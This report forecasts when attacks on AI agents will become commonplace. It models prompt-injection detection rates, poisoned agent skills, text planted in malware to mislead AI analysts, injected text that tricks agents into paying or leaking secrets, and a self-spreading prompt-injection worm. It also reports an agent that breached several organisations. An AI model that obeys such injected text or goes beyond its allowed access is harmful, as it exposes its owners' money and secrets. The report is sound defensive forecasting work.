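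The denominator, "observed prompts", includes only prompts that Check Point's products monitor, so it leaves out organisations that aren't customers and unmonitored AI tools, such as an agent on an employee's home computer. It also counts prompts rather than people or attackers, and a company testing its own defences could send thousands of malicious prompts in an afternoon.

Some detections will also be false alarms. If a share *m* of prompts is malicious, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of harmless ones, the share it flags in total is

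*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)

Suppose 0.1% of prompts are malicious, and the detector flags 90% of them and 0.9% of harmless prompts. It would then flag about 1% of all prompts, but only one in eleven of those would be malicious. Check Point doesn't publish the detector's false-alarm rate. False alarms could explain the rise only if they became more common, because in March the detector flagged only about 0.2% of prompts. That could have happened if Check Point changed the detector, or if customers began sending the kind of long, instruction-filled prompts that agents use.

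Even a correctly detected attack may have failed. Check Point's product may have blocked the prompt, the model may have ignored it, or the agent may have lacked the tool it needed to carry it out. If all the detections in May were real attacks and they worked as often as attempts in Gray Swan's contests, about 3% of the time, then about 3 prompts in 10,000 would have led an agent to do what an attacker wanted. At that rate, a company whose agents handle a million prompts a month would still have about 300 successful attacks a month.

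## When will attacks on AI defences and agents be commonplace?

Poisoned software for AI agents will probably be commonplace by the end of 2027, and text that misleads AI malware analysts by the middle of 2028. Theft by indirect prompt injection is more likely to become commonplace in 2028 or 2029, and adversarial examples made with gradients will probably still be rare at the end of 2031. These dates are this report's own estimates, based on how long similar techniques took to spread, a mathematical model of how innovations spread, and the conditions that make an attack worthwhile.

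### How long similar techniques took

A forecaster can assume that a new technique will spread about as fast as similar ones did. Double extortion and ClickFix became commonplace within about 18 months of their first known use, while deepfake fraud took at least five years. On that basis, an attack that criminals first tried in early 2026 could become commonplace any time from mid-2027 to 2031 or later.

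The forecast depends mostly on which past technique each attack seems to resemble. Text that misleads an AI analyst resembles ClickFix because anyone who sees it can copy it. Indirect prompt injection for theft is closer to deepfake fraud, which criminals could not use widely until the technology around it improved.

Forecasts like this also give dates that are too early if they leave out techniques that have not spread. The table below shows the time from public demonstration to first known hostile use for eight techniques covered earlier in this report.

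| Technique | Demonstrated | First known hostile use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022 | 3 days |
| Deepfakes | 2016 | Late 2017 | 1 to 2 years |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | February 2026 | 3 years |
| SQL injection | December 1998 | September 2004 | 5 years 9 months |
| Ransomware with public-key encryption | 1996 | By 2006 | About 10 years |
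| Spectre | January 2018 | None confirmed | Almost 9 years so far |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | None confirmed | About 12 years so far |
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | 2013 | None confirmed | About 13 years so far |

Attackers have used five of the eight techniques, after a median wait of three years. They took five years and nine months to use half of the eight.

Records for techniques that criminals have not yet used stop today, which complicates estimates for longer waits. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each technique only for as long as its record lasts. Four of the eight techniques were still unused after almost nine years. Spectre's record ends at that point, which leaves three. Criminals used one of those, public-key ransomware, after about ten years, so the estimated share still unused falls to ½ × ⅔, or one third.

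Eight cases chosen because they are interesting can't give a reliable rate. Researchers have demonstrated thousands of other attacks that have since been forgotten, and including most of those would lengthen the waits.

Recent cases can also mislead, as they do in Zero Day Clock's medians, because they have had less time to finish. Giving every case the same amount of time avoids this. AIUseCaseHub's *The state of enterprise AI* (2026) does so by measuring the share of companies that began a second documented AI project within a year of their first. That share rose from 16% for companies that began their first project in 2021 to 64% for those that began in 2024, though the figures still leave out companies that never began a second project.

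### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing researcher Frank Bass published a model of how households take up new products such as televisions. It assumes that people adopt a product either independently or because others already have it. If *F*(*t*) is the share of eventual adopters who have the product by time *t*, the rate at which the remaining ones adopt it is

*p* + *qF*(*t*)

Here *p* is the rate of independent adoption and *q* is the rate of imitation. Starting from no adopters, this gives

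*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Setting *F*(*t*) to one half and solving for *t* gives the time at which half of the eventual adopters have adopted:

*t* = ln(2 + *q*/*p*) / (*p* + *q*)

The table shows the share of adopters for two values of *p*, with *q* at 0.3 a month. The values are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for attacks on AI systems.

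| | *p* = 0.02 a month | *p* = 0.002 a month |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 27% | 3% |
| After 12 months | 74% | 19% |
| After 24 months | 99% | 90% |
| Half of adopters reached | 9 months | 17 months |

If independent adoption is ten times rarer, the time to the halfway point only about doubles, because most adoption comes from imitation once a few attackers have started. *p* should be higher when a working proof of concept is public. *q* should be higher when outsiders can see that an attack succeeds, as they could when ransomware gangs published stolen files. A thief who tricks agents into making small payments has no reason to advertise it, so *q* would be low.

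The model is much less useful in the early months, when forecasters need it most, because it predicts what share of the eventual adopters have adopted, but not how many there will be. Five gangs using a technique after six months could be 27% of about 19 eventual users, if *p* is 0.02, or 3% of about 150, if *p* is 0.002. In the first case, the technique will never be very common.

Bass also assumed that *p* and *q* stay constant and that nobody stops using the product. A ready-made tool can suddenly raise both rates. A fix can also make attackers abandon a technique, as happened with many jailbreak prompts after OpenAI's November 2023 update.

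Data on attacks only weakly support the model. Kodituwakku and colleagues studied six flaws, and the curve for a flaw in Barracuda's email filter came closest to the predicted S-shape. After an initial batch, investigators published about one new address or name every three days until day 17, then about three a day until day 23. But there were only 31 in total, and the study plotted each curve as a share of the number known at the end, so every curve had to reach 100% whether or not attackers had stopped.

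### What an attack needs before it pays

A third approach is to identify the conditions an attack needs and estimate when they will exist. Attacks on agents need many agents in use, with access to money or secrets, and tools that do most of the attacker's work.

The fake licence page that Zscaler described, which asked agents for $3, shows why these conditions matter. Suppose that 1,000 agents a day read such a page, 1% of them can pay without asking their owners, and 15% of those do. The page earns $4.50 a day, so its makers would earn more from phishing. If 50,000 agents a day read it, 10% can pay, and the same 15% of those do, it earns $2,250 a day without any improvement in the attack. An attack like this can stay rare for years and then become attractive within months, so extrapolating from the years when it was rare would miss the change.

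This approach assumes that the forecaster has listed all the conditions and that attackers notice when they hold. Techniques that haven't spread can reveal missing conditions. Spectre, for example, had plenty of targets and a ready-made exploit, but criminals had easier methods. The list for agents therefore needs a fourth condition, that the attack must pay better than the alternatives.

### How many agents are there, and what can they reach?

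Use of agents grew very quickly in 2026, at first mostly among programmers. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that its coding agent had more than 5 million weekly users on 2 June, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were office workers other than developers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. By the end of September, Codex and the related ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with June's because it includes a second product.

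Companies have adopted agents less evenly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, carried out for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

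Other surveys give much higher or lower figures, depending on the question. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently. The 79% may matter more to an attacker, since one agent with the right password can be enough to get in.

Many agents also load instructions, such as skills, that other people wrote. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that 26.6% of Codex users used skills. If that share applied to the 5 million users Codex had in early June, about 1.3 million people a week were using them. Not all of them ran strangers' code, because people also write their own skills or get them from colleagues. The same study found that more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week, which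 leaves less time to check what each one installs.

Less is known about what agents are allowed to do without a person's approval. In an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) puts the July figure at 75%. The fall may partly reflect who answered, but it suggests that organisations don't automatically give agents more access as they deploy more of them.

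None of these surveys covered how many agents can spend money, and attackers who want direct payments may not have many suitable targets. Attackers who want secrets already have plenty, because coding agents routinely work on computers that hold passwords and access keys.

### What others have forecast

The most detailed official forecast is *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It uses the British government's probability scale, on which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%.

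The agency judged that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to companies' networks and data. It named direct and indirect prompt injection, ordinary software flaws and supply-chain attacks as methods that already worked. The prediction came true within a year, when criminals tampered with LiteLLM and distributed malicious OpenClaw skills. But it was fairly safe, because a single attack would have fulfilled it and the agency didn't say how common such attacks would be.

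The agency also called fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. Four months later, Chinese spies used AI to do most of the work in a campaign, though people still made the main decisions. The frameworks that Google described in late 2026 need even less supervision. The forecast may still prove right, but with a probability of about 30%, such attacks would not be very surprising either.

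One of the forecast's weaker judgements was that only highly capable states would make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term, while most other groups would adapt available models. Most groups did use available models, but so did the Chinese spies. One criminal used a commercial coding agent to attack 17 organisations only two months after the forecast.

Forecasts for 2027 mostly predict more attacks on agents. Gibson (2026) reports in *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* that Kaspersky expects attacks involving agents to become increasingly common. Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks, and its forecast would be correct even if cases rose only from ten to twenty.

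In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, the security commentator Miessler (2026) describes a scenario involving a worm made of text. An attacker spends months collecting email addresses, web forms and other places where AI systems read incoming text, then waits for freely available models to match GPT-6 or Fable 5. Miessler expected them to do so by late 2026 or early 2027.

Such a worm would spread by making each captured agent send the text to others. Suppose that an agent can write to *k* contacts, that a share *a* of them have an agent that reads and sends mail, and that each message works with probability *s*. The worm grows only if

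*k* × *a* × *s* > 1

If each captured agent has 200 contacts, 10% of them use suitable agents, and the success rate is 3%, each captured agent captures 0.6 others on average and the worm dies out. If 20% use suitable agents, each captures 1.2 others and the worm grows. The success rate could be much higher than 3% if many people used the same model and the attacker had found a message that worked on it.

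Predictions of physical disasters are more cautious. A list of questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus gave an 11% chance that an attack on AI systems would cause a significant US blackout before 2028.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts have tended to underestimate what AI can do, but they have not consistently underestimated how soon attackers would use it. In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected attackers to impersonate people with synthetic speech, automate hacking, and use adversarial examples and poisoned training data to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

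The first known voice-cloning fraud followed 13 months later. Criminals were first seen using agents to carry out much of an intrusion in 2025, after the five years had ended. Almost nine years on, no real attack has been confirmed to use gradient-based adversarial examples. The researchers had identified the right dangers, but they could infer little about timing from what was possible in a laboratory.

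Metaculus forecasts have been wrong in both directions. A 2023 question, *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported*, asked when such a system would first be reported to have done significant harm in someone's hands. The median forecast was May 2024. The criminal campaign with Claude Code came 14 months after that date, and the question was still unresolved in late 2025. Only 43 people had made a forecast, during the excitement over the first agents.

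In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median of July 2028. *The main AI and cybersecurity trends for 2027* (Williams, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that found a flaw, reached the internet and breached several organisations in 2026. If that incident meets the question's definition, the median was about two years too late, the opposite of the earlier error.

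*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scored 18 months of forecasts, helps to explain this pattern. It found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

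Forecasts of AI's effects on society were closer. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters were also right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output by now. Revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but Todd's revenue forecast may turn out too high.

The same difference appeared in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close for most benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, which measures hacking skill. That underestimate is a reason to bring the dates forward a little. But an attacker's decision to switch methods also depends on money and habits, so it resembles adoption by companies more than a benchmark score, and capable attacks may not all spread at once.

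Specialists in AI security were reasonably accurate about the near future of prompt injection. For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked colleagues at a machine-learning conference for the worst outcome they expected that year. Twelve chose malicious code and 11 chose stolen data, including some who chose both, but only three chose money. Yiming Zhang imagined an agent following hidden instructions in a project's files and installing unsafe software, and an agent tried to do much the same in October 2026. Zhang also guessed that damage would stay below $10 million in 2025, and no known incident contradicts that. Javier Rando expected attackers to prefer other methods that were more profitable and took less effort, which fits what criminals did.

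Forecasts of dramatic events have a poor record by comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or agents would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the United Nations, but none had when it checked. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Someone checking that claim would need to know how many attacks there would have been without AI.

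### Estimates for four attacks

None of the three approaches gives reliable dates alone, and there is no formula for weighing them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining historical data with expert opinion, or relying on opinion where data are scarce. But suitable experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts for only one of its risk models, the one on ransomware, and used language models to simulate experts for the others.

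The probabilities below are this report's own judgements and do not come from a panel of experts. An attack counts as commonplace when the public record shows that it meets all three tests.

| Attack | Several groups in two attacker classes? | Ready-made? | Regularly in incident reports? | This report's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned agent software | Partly | Mostly | Yes | 80% by December 2027 |
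| Text that misleads AI malware analysis | Yes | Yes | Not yet | 75% by June 2028 |
| Indirect prompt injection for theft | No | Partly | No | 60% between July 2027 and December 2029 |
| Gradient-based adversarial examples | No | Partly | No | 10% by December 2031 |

### Poisoned agent software

Several criminal groups already tamper with software that agents use, and investigators reported such cases repeatedly in 2026. The groups need few new tools because they can put ordinary password stealers inside a skill or package. These attacks aren't yet commonplace because no second class of attacker has clearly adopted them. The only likely example is the Amazon Q intruder, who was probably a hobbyist and whose code didn't run.

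States have a clear reason to follow. North Korean groups have planted malicious packages for programmers for years, and aiming them at agents would take little extra work. Each poisoned package also becomes more valuable as the number of agents grows. Recent techniques took 7½ to 15 months to reach a second class of attacker. Counting from the malicious OpenClaw skills of February 2026, the same delay would put state use between September 2026 and May 2027.

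Williams reports that Kaspersky had counted more than 92,000 attacks by May 2026. These attacks used malware and unwanted programs disguised as popular AI services. They deceive people looking for an agent, rather than tampering with software that an agent loads, so they are better evidence that criminals see users of agents as profitable victims than that attacks on agents are commonplace.

The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that states use the method without anyone identifying them. One confirmed state operation through a poisoned skill or agent package would raise the estimate to nearly 100%. If few new cases appeared for two consecutive quarters after marketplaces began checking publishers' identities, the estimate would fall to perhaps 50%.

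### Text that misleads AI malware analysis

Only the third test is still unmet. Talos's 84 samples in a year and a half are too few for such text to be a regular part of incident reports.

Malware text meant to manipulate language models would be commonplace by now if it had spread as fast as ClickFix after Skynet came to light in June 2025. The delay suggests that the text has given attackers little benefit so far. But adding it takes almost no effort, and more defenders are giving suspicious files to language models. A popular malware-building kit could spread the text to thousands of files by including it automatically.

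That event would bring the date forward to 2027, as would an incident-response firm listing the text as a common way to avoid detection. The estimate would fall if defenders routinely removed or flagged such text before a model read it, because the text, though effortless to add, could then expose the malware.

### Indirect prompt injection for theft

This category covers hidden text that makes an agent hand over money, secrets or access keys. Criminals' payment pages have no confirmed victims, nobody has identified the Cline attacker, and no state is known to have used hidden text this way.

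Three things must happen for the attack to be commonplace by the end of 2029. Enough agents must have access to money or secrets, which seems about 95% likely. Injections must still work often enough to compete with phishing and stolen passwords, which is perhaps 80% likely. A second class of attacker must use them and investigators must report it regularly, which is perhaps 90% likely if the first two things happen. Multiplying these probabilities gives 68%, or roughly 70%. About 10 percentage points of that belong before July 2027, which leaves 60% for the range in the table.

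The 80% is the most doubtful number because the evidence conflicts on whether agents are becoming safer. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) stresses that attacks succeeded against all 13 models in Gray Swan's contest. But Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw agent that used Claude Opus 4.6 and failed to make it reveal a secret.

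If the 6,000 attempts were independent, the success rate was very probably below 0.05%, since a rate that high would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. In the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time, ten times that rate. However, many of the 6,000 attempts were probably alike, and the agent had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets or run commands because of anything in an email, which an ordinary owner may not give.

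A confirmed theft from hundreds of agents' owners would move the range about a year earlier, and so would a tool for sale whose buyers can show that it works. A worm like the one Miessler describes could do the same within days. The range should move later if attack success rates below 0.05% become normal for ordinary agents, or if payment companies require a person to approve every new recipient.

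### Gradient-based adversarial examples

Researchers share free code for making adversarial examples, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, released in 2018. Attackers normally also need a copy of the target model, which the code doesn't include, so the technique is only partly ready-made.

A simple rule helps with events that haven't happened yet. If today is a random moment in the total wait, and *T* years have already passed, the chance that the wait ends within the next *d* years is

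*d* / (*T* + *d*)

After 13 years without a confirmed use, the chance of a first one within the next five is 5/18, or 28%. To be commonplace by then, the technique would also have to spread to a second class and appear regularly in reports. If that happens in about a third of the cases where someone starts using it, the chance of it being commonplace is 9%, rounded to 10% in the table.

AI agents could make this estimate too low. An agent that can write and test code may be able to build such an attack on a freely available model in an afternoon, without a specialist. But the same agent can also try thousands of ordinary changes to a malicious file, so simple trial and error becomes easier too. Criminals will have a reason to switch only where it fails.

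The use of gradients is also hard to detect, because a file altered with them may look much like one altered by trial and error. Investigators would probably need the attacker's own tools to tell the difference. If police seized a criminal group's computers and found a copy of a security company's model beside code for computing its gradients, the estimate should rise to about 30%. A second find like this, in a state group's tools, would raise it further.
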